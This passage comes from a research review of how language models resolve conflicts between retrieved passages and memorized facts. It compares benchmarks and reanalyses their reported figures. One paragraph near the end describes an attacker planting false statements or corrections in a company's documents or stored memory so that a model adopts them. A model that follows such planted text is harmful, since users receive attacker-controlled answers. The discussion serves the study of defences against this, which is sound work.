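Su and colleagues concluded that detailed text makes models trust external knowledge more. A simpler explanation is that the detail left only one correct answer, which the models found. The three largest models did this far better than Gemma 7B, so some of the susceptibility recorded in the earlier test may instead be a better ability to match a question to the right passage. The averages supposedly cover all three types of conflict, but Su and colleagues describe no added detail for misinformation questions. If the ratio for misinformation questions had stayed near 60%, the overall average could not have fallen below 20%, so the published averages probably exclude them.

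Future dates cause a further problem, because models can recognize them without knowing the fact itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, used the same three types of conflict in a larger dataset, MisBench, with 431,113 questions and 10,346,712 passages. They asked twelve models whether a passage was misinformation. Every passage in this test was misinformation, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%, but the differences between the types are still informative. All twelve models flagged future-dated passages most often. Among passages about single facts that it knew, Qwen2.5-14B flagged 99.3% of the future-dated ones and 68.9% of those with only a false fact. For facts it did not know, it still flagged 99.3% of the future-dated ones, so it was probably relying on the date.

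Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, reused temporal items from ConflictBank to test how models handle contradictions between passages. They first added a date to every statement to make the order of events unambiguous. Because a date can change which answer is correct, two people checked each item. The temporal questions also include items from another dataset, and GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models on them, at 68.0%. This score is easier to interpret than a memorization ratio because each question has one answer that people have confirmed.

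Later readers have also misunderstood the word "conflict". *MillStone* (2025), for example, describes temporal and semantic conflicts as claims whose dates or logic don't make sense, but the passage about the writer is logical and describes a different person.

### Training on contradictory text

Having millions of passages also let Su and colleagues study what happens when the contradictions appear in a model's training data instead of its prompt. They used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on ordinary text. One run used only true passages, and the others mixed true and altered ones in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. Every run used 1.06 billion tokens. The table gives the retention rate when the models later answered closed-book.

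| Model | True only | 2:1 | 1:1 | 2:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4% | 36.5% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 36.4% | 31.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 70.8% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 61.0% |

The first mixture caused most of the drop in Llama 3's and Mistral's scores, and adding more altered passages lowered them only a little further. Qwen1.5-4B's score fell much less. The text of both versions also reports a drop of 41.5% for Llama 2 7B, but that model is not one of the three the researchers trained, it is not in the chart, and the number matches none of the plotted results. Mistral's score fell from 58.3% to 36.4%, and the reported drop of 37.6% is a proportion of the starting score, not percentage points.

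The altered passages may not explain all of the losses. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the models trained on fewer true passages as the share of altered ones grew. The 2:3 mixture contained about 0.42 billion tokens of true text, compared with 1.06 billion in the control run. The altered text also came from all three types of conflict, and much of it did not contradict the true facts. A run with 0.42 billion tokens of true passages and unrelated text for the remainder would separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of training on fewer true passages.

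Giving the models the true passage along with the question reversed nearly all the damage. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 then chose the original answer more than 99% of the time after every mixture, but Mistral's score with the true passage fell from 99.5% in the control run to 93.8% after the 1:1 mixture. Su and colleagues' conclusion that conflicts in training do not affect the ability to follow a document therefore isn't quite right for Mistral.

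Su and colleagues then gave the trained versions of Qwen1.5-4B altered passages. Given only an altered passage, the model chose the substitute 97.5% of the time after training on true text and 98.2% to 98.5% after training on the mixtures. Given one true and one altered passage in random order, it chose the substitute 41.8% of the time after true text and 43.0% to 43.8% after the mixtures. When the altered passage came last, the rates were 77.5% and 80.5% to 82.1%. Su and colleagues infer that a model with conflicting memories relies more on its documents, but the increases are small and do not grow with the share of altered text. Passage order had a much larger effect. If the 41.8% is the average of both orders, the model trained on true text chose the substitute only about 6% of the time when the altered passage came first, compared with 77.5% when it came last.

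### ConflictKG and one changed fact among true ones

In ConflictBank, a language model writes each passage from one fact and two descriptions and makes up the rest. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, used more of Wikidata in their dataset, ConflictKG. For each question, they retrieved a subgraph, which is a group of connected facts about the question's subject. They changed the one fact that contains the answer and had a language model write a passage from the whole group. A second passage, written from the unaltered group, served as the control. The dataset has 4,466 items.

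The prompt specified that the answer should appear only once and take some reasoning to find. This avoids the repetition in Xie and colleagues' passage about Néma. But only one fact changes, so a passage for a question about a film's director might name a new director while keeping the real cast and year, which still point to the original director. *CRiT-QA* avoids this problem by replacing linked facts together.

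GPT-4o checked that each changed fact had a suitable type and contradicted the true one. The researchers also checked 200 random items by hand and found that more than 99% were relevant, contradictory and consistent with the underlying facts. They told the models to use only the supplied text and had GPT-4o judge the free-form answers. Besides ordinary decoding, they tested context-aware decoding and their own method, DCRD, which uses the model's attention to the passage to predict whether there is a conflict. It applies a correction similar to context-aware decoding only if it predicts one.

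| Model | Changed fact: ordinary | Context-aware | DCRD | True facts: ordinary | Context-aware | DCRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.8% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 83.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.4% | 49.7% | 68.0% | 75.9% | 22.9% | 77.1% |

Under ordinary decoding, changing one fact in the passage lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points. Conflict with memory is a likely cause, but part of the gap arises because memory that agrees with the true passage raises scores on the control items. ConflictKG labels an item as a conflict if the fact was changed, regardless of what the tested model knows, so an unaltered passage counts as a control even when it contradicts a model's mistaken memory.

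DCRD's results suggest that this happens. The method uses ordinary decoding when it predicts no conflict, so its gain of 9.2 points for Llama 2 7B on true passages must come from items it treated as conflicts. Some of those passages may in fact have conflicted with the model's memory, even though the dataset labels them as non-conflicting. The predictor's performance also depends partly on the kind of passage it was trained on. When Zhou, Li and colleagues trained it on NQ-Swap instead of ConflictKG, Llama 2 7B's overall accuracy on ConflictKG fell from 81.1% to 76.9%, still well above the 66.0% of ordinary decoding.

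Llama 2 7B appeared to follow the passage much more often on ConflictBank than on ConflictKG. On ConflictBank, its memorization ratio with a single altered passage was below 10%, so it nearly always preferred the substitute to the original answer. On ConflictKG, it gave the passage's answer only 53.8% of the time. The instructions would suggest the opposite result, because ConflictKG's prompt told the model to use only the passage, while ConflictBank's asked it to use the evidence "and your knowledge". ConflictKG's harder passages, free-form answers and inclusion of errors that match neither answer probably account for much of the difference.

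## From 2024: comparison with real documents

Most of the altered passages in ConflictBank and earlier benchmarks are false, but companies usually add retrieval to a language model because its knowledge is missing or out of date and the documents are better. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested that situation by giving genuine passages to models that had answered a question wrongly from memory. The three models in the main experiments kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The high rates reported in 2021 came from a study that measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

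### Four meanings of "realistic"

Researchers who call a conflict realistic may mean any of four things:

- The passage reads naturally, without leftover details that clash with its answer. Xie and colleagues found this missing from swapped passages.
- The substitute is plausible, so that a reader without special knowledge would have no reason to doubt it.
- The document is right and the model is wrong.
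- A retrieval system would actually return such a document for the question.

A passage can have one of these properties and lack the others. The passage about Néma is fluent but implausible, because it makes a town in Mauritania the capital of France. Xie and colleagues' passage about *The Cardinal* names the film's real producer, but ChatGPT wrote the evidence for it. A genuine web page may be clumsy, irrelevant or false. When two tests give different results, it helps to check which of these properties differ between them.

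### True documents and wrong answers

Kortukov and colleagues took questions and passages from six datasets, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and NewsQA. They first asked each model every question closed-book. They discarded the questions it answered correctly and those where its wrong answer did not contradict the passage, for example because it was too broad. They then asked the remaining questions again with the passage. In one example, the closed-book answer is that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage he caught cholera.

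The share of answers that stayed the same corresponds to the retention rate, except that the model's own wrong answer replaces the original answer. The table also includes GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested separately.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: kept | correct | Mixtral 8x7B: kept | correct | GPT-3.5: kept | correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 79.6% | 1.7% | 76.9% | 1.7% | 84.0% |
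| SQuAD | 0.4% | 90.3% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 0.1% | 95.5% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 72.0% | 0.5% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 79.3% | 6.2% | 74.3% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 69.5% | 5.4% | 72.2% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 79.6% | 1.2% | 82.3% | 1.3% | 87.0% |

Mistral-7B, the third model in the main experiments, kept its original answer in 0.1% to 3.3% of cases. GPT-3.5's rate of 12.0% on TriviaQA is the highest in the study and corresponds to a memorization ratio of about 15%. Most failures were new wrong answers, which made up about a fifth of all answers. The researchers read 100 of these from Mixtral on Natural Questions and found that 42 had the wrong format and 23 were actually correct.

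Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models ignoring retrieved documents "is not a significant practical problem". They contrasted their rates with those of Longpre and colleagues, which reached 20% on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA. However, those two figures come from T5 readers answering the questions they had been trained on, and low rates are possible without real documents. With swapped passages, the Natural Questions reader gave the original answer only 1% of the time on new questions with unfamiliar answers, and GPT-3's rate was only 4.5% with the help of worked examples.

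The prompts also favoured answers from the passage. For each dataset, Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 instructions and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. For four of the six datasets, the chosen instruction was to extract the answer directly from the context. Zhou and colleagues had earlier cut a model's memorization ratio on swapped passages from 35% to 9% just by rewording the prompt.

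The scoring rule also affected the results. Kortukov and colleagues used a trained model, BEM, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. When they switched to exact match and dropped their filters, the rate on Natural Questions rose to 7.3%, because many answers counted as wrong were correct answers in a different form. They attribute this result to Llama 2 7B, but the changes printed beside it fit Mistral-7B's main results. The increase is large for either model.

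It's also unclear how many of the wrong answers were beliefs rather than guesses, which a passage can easily override. The prompt led models to answer every question, and the researchers had no check like Xie and colleagues' answer-consistency test to remove guesses. For Llama 2 7B, 82% of NewsQA questions counted as conflicts, probably because the model couldn't have learned the details of most of the news stories.

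A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four models gave an outdated answer although other prompts could draw out the newer fact. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. A true document might likewise bring out an answer the model already had.

### When the wrong answer is also in the passage

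Kortukov and colleagues noticed that many of the remembered answers that models kept also appeared in the passage. For example, one question asks for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage says that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model's remembered answer is Beyoncé. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong remembered answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all passages, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of the passages where the model kept that answer.

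They called this effect parametric bias, meaning that a model is more likely to fail to correct a wrong answer it remembers when that answer also appears in the passage. This raised the failure rate by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 2.1 to 10.0 for Mixtral and 2.4 to 21.4 for GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer about 9% of the time when the passage mentioned it and 0.6% when it did not.

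The pattern doesn't prove that memory causes the failure, because anyone who skims that passage might answer Beyoncé, whatever they remember about the show. So the researchers ran two interventions.

In the first, Kortukov and colleagues masked the remembered answer in the passage by replacing its first token with a space. Retention fell, for example from 1.4% to 0.7% for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. But the share of correct answers never rose by more than 0.9 points, and in most cases it fell slightly, because the models tended to give another wrong answer instead of finding the correct one. They suspect that limited reading ability explains some of the failures.

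The second intervention added the remembered answer after the passage, on a line that began "Unrelated text:". A careful reader would ignore this line. The table shows how often the models kept their wrong answer without and with it.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% → 12.5% | 1.7% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 3.3% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% → 12.0% | 0.1% → 2.8% | 0.1% → 0.5% |
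| NewsQA | 0.8% → 7.6% | 0.5% → 4.5% | 0.5% → 1.1% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% → 11.0% | 6.2% → 16.1% | 12.0% → 21.5% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% → 6.6% | 3.4% → 8.0% | 5.4% → 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% → 7.3% | 1.2% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 2.4% |

Retention rose for every model and dataset. But the added line puts a short, answer-like phrase directly before the question, and the model might tend to repeat any name placed there. Kortukov and colleagues don't report a comparison with a wrong answer that the model had *not* given closed-book, which would show how much of the increase comes from memory.

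Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on each dataset reduced the average increase from 7.9 to 4.3 points. Worked examples in the prompt did not remove the bias and sometimes made models keep more wrong answers. For Llama 2 70B on SearchQA, the rate rose from 4.1% to 8.9%. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar rise with examples that used original passages.

Real documents create many opportunities for this failure. An article about the US presidency, for instance, also names former presidents. Kortukov and colleagues checked FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and found the model's remembered answer on the source web page for 23% to 33% of questions. Between 44% and 62% of those answers were wrong, so a wrong remembered answer was on the page for roughly 10% to 21% of all questions. Entity substitution cannot reveal this failure, because a correct swap removes every mention of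 the original answer.

These experiments all used a single relevant passage that contained the right answer, so they don't show what a model does when its retriever returns an outdated or irrelevant document.

### Right and wrong memories in the same test

Correcting a wrong belief and overturning a right one are different tasks. A model that followed its passage whenever it was unsure and its memory whenever it was sure could correct nearly all its mistakes and still reject most swapped passages. A low retention rate on the first task would then be weak evidence of a low rate on the second.

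Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both tasks with the same models and prompt. They had GPT-4o write nearly 1,300 questions from drug information pages, Olympic records, news reports and Wikipedia articles. They then changed the answer in each source text by different amounts. They multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names and places with a similar real name, an invented one or an absurd one, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

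The left half of the table covers questions where the model was right closed-book and the passage was wrong, and the right half covers the reverse.

| Model | Right memory: kept | followed passage | neither | Wrong memory: kept | followed passage | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% | 90.1% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% | 88.1% | 6.8% |
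| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% | 86.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 90.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 84.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% | 79.3% | 16.6% |

All six models kept a wrong answer over a true document in 4% to 7% of cases, close to the rates that Kortukov and colleagues found, but they kept a right answer over a false document in 21% to 59%. Claude 3 Opus's memorization ratio was about 65% in one task and 4% in the other. Low rates with true documents don't refute high rates with false ones, since the same model can have both.

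The gap in the table could come entirely from differences in plausibility and confidence. Only the wrong passages contain altered answers, some of them absurd, and models tend to be more confident about answers they know. The table therefore doesn't show that models have any other way to tell which source is true.

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from their own. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It answered 20 mg from memory, while the source gives 30 mg. It answered 30 when given the source text and 45 when the dose in the text was changed to 45, but it went back to 20 when the dose was changed to 3, 12 or 300. Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their remembered answer. A rise of 10 percentage points in that answer's probability lowered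 the rate of following the passage by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject area.

This may be sensible behaviour, but it protects only against obvious errors. A dose of 45 mg is still 50% above the limit. The same behaviour would also lead a model to resist a *true* document that reported something surprising.

Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but this holds for only two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The study's "bias" figures are half of the corresponding rates for all six models, apparently because they are shares of both groups of questions combined. For Claude 3 Opus, the "context bias" is 15.7%, while the rate in the table is 31.3%. The dataset also has flaws. One published example gives the Olympic record for the 10,000-metre speed skating race as 49.45 seconds, a speed of about 730 km/h.

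Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy that compares how confident the model is with and without the passage and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. For GPT-4o, this reduced the adoption of false answers from about 61% to 21% (after correcting for the halved figures) but raised the rate of failure on true passages from about 4% to 17%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

Adding four related documents also made the models less likely to follow the passage. GPT-4o followed the false passage in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%, and the true one in 86.8% instead of 90.3%. For Claude 3 Opus, the extra documents did more harm than good, because it followed true passages 12.3 percentage points less often and false ones only 5 points less often. The researchers warn that their rates do not measure errors in ordinary use, because they deliberately filled the dataset with false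 passages.

Later studies have kept the two tasks apart. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats misleading passages and outdated memories as separate problems, with the model expected to favour its memory in the first case and the passage in the second. *HealthContradict* (2025) defines a failure rate for each task on biomedical questions. Its over-reliance rate is the share of wrong closed-book answers that stay wrong after the model reads a correct document. This includes answers that change from one error to another, so it would be higher than the retention rate for the same data. *KScope* (2025) found that when a model consistently gave the same wrong answer, different features of the passage were linked to successful correction, which suggests that firm errors may need a different kind of evidence.

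In some tasks, a conflict between the input and a model's memory seems to do little harm. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it true, some false and some about fictional things. Texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true data, though the gap was three to four times as large when a different language model scored them. The models only had to restate the data, so the task left little doubt about which source to use.

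### Facts that change and facts in dispute

The reason for a conflict might also affect how a model responds. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of fact. Static facts had no recorded edits in Wikidata. Temporal facts had more than one, which the researchers took as a sign that the answer changes over time. Disputable facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back.

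DynamicQA has 5,689 questions, each with two passages that support different answers. For disputable facts, both passages came from the article's edit history. For static and temporal facts, one passage is real, and a program made the other by replacing the answer with a similar entity. DynamicQA is therefore partly an entity-substitution benchmark, and its substitutes are more plausible than the random ones used in 2021.

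Marjanović and colleagues called a model "stubborn" if it kept its original answer when given a passage that supported a different one, and "persuaded" if it switched to the passage's answer.

| Facts | Llama 2 7B: stubborn | persuaded | Mistral-7B: stubborn | persuaded | Qwen2-7B: stubborn | persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.2% | 78.4% | 5.4% | 70.5% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Temporal | 9.4% | 61.0% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 7.5% | 44.8% |
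| Disputable | 9.4% | 63.8% | 6.5% | 62.5% | 7.4% | 59.5% |

Passages changed the models' answers most often for static facts, which never change, and least often for temporal ones. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the training data contains several answers to a question whose answer can change, and that these compete with the passage. They conclude that retrieval will be least effective for the facts that change most often.

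Stubbornness explains only a small part of this difference. Between static and temporal facts, Llama 2's persuaded share fell by 17 points, but its stubborn share rose by only three. Most of the other cases must be answers that changed to something else or already matched the passage. The models' closed-book accuracy was also only between 7% and 13% on static and temporal questions, so many passages had no correct memory to contradict.

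Edits are also an uncertain sign of change, because an editor may be fixing a mistake or adding a second valid answer. In a statistical model for Llama 2, the number of edits was the strongest predictor of persuasion, ahead of the subject's popularity, but all the predictors together explained only 14% of the variation.

*ViAdminShift* (2026) takes its conflicts from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Each conflicting passage was true when it was written, so none contains an invented answer. Most come from old versions of Wikipedia articles, with dated templates used where no article existed. A retrieval system could plausibly return these outdated passages. The reform also changed many connected facts at once, whereas an entity swap changes only one.

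### Evidence from web searches

Kortukov and colleagues assumed that retrieval always works. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked at what a search returns. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and up to five pieces of evidence for each. One piece was the fact-checker's summary, and the others were paragraphs from Google and Bing results, chosen by a ranking model. Two people labelled every piece according to whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.

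About half of the retrieved passages took no clear position on the claim or lacked enough information to settle it. This is the largest difference from swapped and generated passages, which almost always contain an answer. A retrieval system must therefore often recognize that a document doesn't help, an ability that a memorization ratio doesn't measure.

The researchers compared DRUID with two artificial datasets, CounterFact, which consists of single-sentence claims, and ConflictQA, which consists of the passages from Xie and colleagues. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each claim was true without showing it any evidence. Its answers contradicted 97.4% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 58.1% of those in DRUID. In ConflictQA, they contradicted 71.2% of the *refuting* passages.

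The 58.1% conflict rate is at odds with Hagström and colleagues' description of conflicts as rare in retrieved data. The figure covers only passages that take a position, and a model that chose between "true" and "false" at random would contradict about half of those. Many retrieved passages take no position, so conflicts would be a smaller share of everything retrieved. The claims also aren't typical of ordinary questions, since fact-checkers choose claims that people are likely to get wrong.

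To measure how much the evidence changed the models' answers, the researchers introduced a score called ACU. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to "True", "False" and "None". If *p* is the probability of an answer without the evidence and *p′* its probability with it, the change is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p' - p}{1 - p} & \text{if } p' \ge p \\[2ex] \dfrac{p' - p}{p} & \text{if } p' < p \end{cases}$$

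The measure divides the change in each answer's probability by the largest change possible in that direction. The score is the average over the three answers, with the sign reversed for answers that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose evidence that refutes a claim lowers the probability of "True" from 0.60 to 0.30, raises "False" from 0.30 to 0.65 and lowers "None" from 0.10 to 0.05. The scaled changes are −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. After reversing the signs for "True" and "None", the average is 0.5. A negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence, which the researchers called context-repulsion.

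On the artificial datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B responded strongly to supporting evidence but often moved away from refuting evidence. On DRUID, they responded less strongly to supporting evidence and rarely moved away from refuting evidence, so the artificial data exaggerated both effects.

Memory overriding the passage doesn't fully explain repulsion. In CounterFact, the claims are false and the refuting evidence states the true fact, so a model that relied on its memory should have answered in line with that evidence. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the dataset's odd wording may be responsible. If so, some of the resistance recorded on artificial data comes from the format.

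No single property of the evidence in DRUID, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, predicted well how the models would respond to it. The models followed refuting evidence more readily when it came from a fact-checking site. Pages on these sites discuss the claim directly and often state a verdict, so this result doesn't show that the models trusted the source.

Remedies can also look better on artificial data. Yuan and colleagues had found that context-aware decoding gained less on original passages than on swapped ones. In the CUB benchmark of 2025, Hagström and colleagues compared results on CounterFact, swapped Natural Questions and DRUID. The table shows how often four models gave the answer that a conflicting passage supports, first with the default prompt and then with the best of 12 alternatives.

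| Model | CounterFact | Swapped Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% → 95.6% | 54.2% → 49.2% | 47.0% → 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 100.0% | 54.7% → 47.0% | 51.8% → 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 4.9% → 95.3% | 59.9% → 59.9% | 43.2% → 48.7% |
| Command A | 100.0% → 92.8% | 62.7% → 62.7% | 57.3% → 64.4% |

On CounterFact, GPT-4.1 mini almost never followed the passage with the default prompt and always followed it with a better one. The default CounterFact prompt contained only an unfinished sentence, with no instruction to use the passage, while the prompts for the other two datasets already had instructions and examples. The gain mostly shows that the default prompt was poor. The DRUID column measures something slightly different, because many of its "conflicting" passages are insufficient, so the correct response to them is "None".

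*Where Knowledge Collides* reports a similar gap for methods that change a model's internal activity. Four small models were trained on contradictory texts, and the methods were then used to try to switch their answers from one version of a fact to the other. One method copies the activity of a single attention layer from a model trained without the contradictions. At the best layer for each model, it succeeded in 21% to 67% of cases on invented biographies and in 14% to 43% on DynamicQA. These conflicts are within a model's memory, so the result is only indirect evidence about conflicts between a passage and memory. The DynamicQA texts also included swapped answers, so the label "real-world" fits them only loosely.

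### What artificial swaps are good for

Real documents make it harder to find out why a model gave an answer. DRUID and CounterFact differ in subject matter, length, wording and source of evidence, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. *MemoReason* makes the same criticism of studies that compare one dataset of invented facts with a different dataset of real ones. With a swapped passage, the original serves as a control because it is identical apart from one name. DynamicQA lacks matched items, which prevented one of the experiments in *Where Knowledge Collides*.

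A known and unlikely substitute, such as "Taiwan" in the 2021 example, also gives clearer evidence than a real document does that the model used the passage. If a model changes its answer from malaria to cholera after reading a true account of Tesla's illness, it may have taken "cholera" from the passage, or the passage may only have helped it retrieve the answer from its training.

With real text, people also have to decide what each document supports. DRUID's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For claims from one of the seven sources, the score was 0.50. The annotators who checked DynamicQA's disputable questions reached 0.44. When a program swaps entities, the expected answer is set in advance, provided the program replaces every mention correctly.

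Programs can also produce far more items than can be collected from real documents. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) note in *MAGIC* that conflicts collected from Wikipedia are realistic but limited in coverage, while generated ones are plentiful but less natural. The Wikipedia collection they used had 103 items after they removed duplicates, compared with 553,117 questions in ConflictBank. With 103 items, a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, too wide to distinguish models that differ by two or three.

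Finally, some real documents are false on purpose. If an attacker plants a false statement in a company's files, it can conflict with a correct answer in the model's memory, as in a swapped-passage test, but here a low retention rate is harmful. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested corrections added to stored text that a model consults when answering. In its set-up, the model adopted a false correction nearly as readily as a true one if the correction named the question. Anyone who controls the wording of such corrections can therefore control the answer.

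However, an attacker is unlikely to use something as implausible as Mary Quant as the guardian of heaven. Tests of this risk therefore need believable substitutes, such as the 45 mg dose in ClashEval, and text written to persuade.

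## 2023 to 2026: one-sentence swaps repeated across models and wordings

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used a single false sentence as the swapped passage before each question, across tens of thousands of prompts. A 2026 replication on 31 models confirmed much of what they found. It also showed that rewording the question could make a model switch from always following the sentence to almost always ignoring it.

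### One false capital

In this design, the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The model has followed the prompt's statement if its reply contains "London" and has answered from memory if it contains "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 models and the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also less likely to accept a false answer that appeared often, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

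The second result is the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found with people, where readers accepted famous substitutes more readily. The difference may come from the choice of substitutes. Every false capital is the real capital of another country, and a model probably links Beijing to China more strongly than Palikir to Micronesia.

Larger models gave the real capital more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the real capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%, a memorization ratio of 62%. Yu and colleagues write that the models named one of the two cities in at least 80% of cases, but the two shares for this model add up to 69%.

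The researchers also found one attention head (a small component that moves information between words) that promoted the memorized capital. Reversing and weakening its output raised the share of answers giving the false capital from 26% to 86%. The same adjustment did not work on the more varied facts in CounterFact, where both memorized and false answers became rarer.

### Six kinds of fact

Capitals are unusually well known, and one relation may not represent others. Li, Chen and Tong built a wider dataset, ParaConflict, for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. It has about 200 facts each on capitals, official languages and company founders, and about 500 each on athletes' sports, company headquarters and book authors. The facts come from Wikidata, and the researchers checked them with GPT-4 and by hand.

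Each fact has three prompts. The clean prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of". The substitution prompt puts a false sentence before it, saying he plays tennis. The coherent prompt adds a paragraph about his dominance in tennis. GPT-4o wrote one template paragraph for each relation, and a program filled in the names. Only the true answer counts as correct, so the test treats the added text as misinformation.

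Llama 2 7B completed 82.5% of the clean prompts correctly, averaged over the six relations. One false sentence reduced this to 25.9%, and the coherent paragraph reduced it to 0.2%. The effect of the false sentence varied widely between relations. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.0% for book authors, but from 75.2% to 1.1% for company headquarters.

ParaConflict also cast doubt on the idea of fixed "memory" and "context" heads. It switched off each attention head in Google's Gemma 2B in turn and ranked the heads by how much this increased the model's use of a false sentence. When a coherent paragraph replaced the sentence, switching off two of the top four heads had the opposite effect. A head's role can therefore depend on how the text presents the false claim.

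### Model size in the 2026 replication

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller published *Memory vs. Context*, which repeats the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, eleven versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and nine of Mistral's Ministral-3. The researchers paired 218 countries with false capitals to make 47,299 prompts and took the other five relations from ParaConflict.

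The main measure is the retention rate. The table gives its average over the 31 models and its rank correlation with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher rate than a smaller one.

| Relation | Prompts | Average retention rate | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
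| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |

Larger models used their memory more on all six relations, as larger T5 models had in 2021. All six correlations are statistically significant, but the significance calculation treats the 31 models as independent, when many are versions of one another. On ConflictBank's two-passage test, by contrast, memorization ratios fell with size.

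Within families, the pattern is less regular. Averaged over all countries in the published results, Pythia's retention rate on capitals rose from 3% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 2.8 billion, then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion and 44% at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues tested Pythia models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, so their series stopped at the size with the highest rate. The replication's rate for the 1.4-billion model was 39%, close to their 43%.

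### Where the frequency effect disappears

*Memory vs. Context* estimated how common each country's name is from general word-frequency data, since the training text of most of the models is not public. The researchers sorted the countries into ten equal groups by frequency and counted a model as supporting the 2023 finding if its retention rate rose clearly with frequency. Of the 31 models, 17 met this standard. The researchers write that most Ministral-3 versions follow the pattern, but only three of the nine met the standard.

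| Model | Retention rate, rarest tenth | Most common tenth | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 21% |
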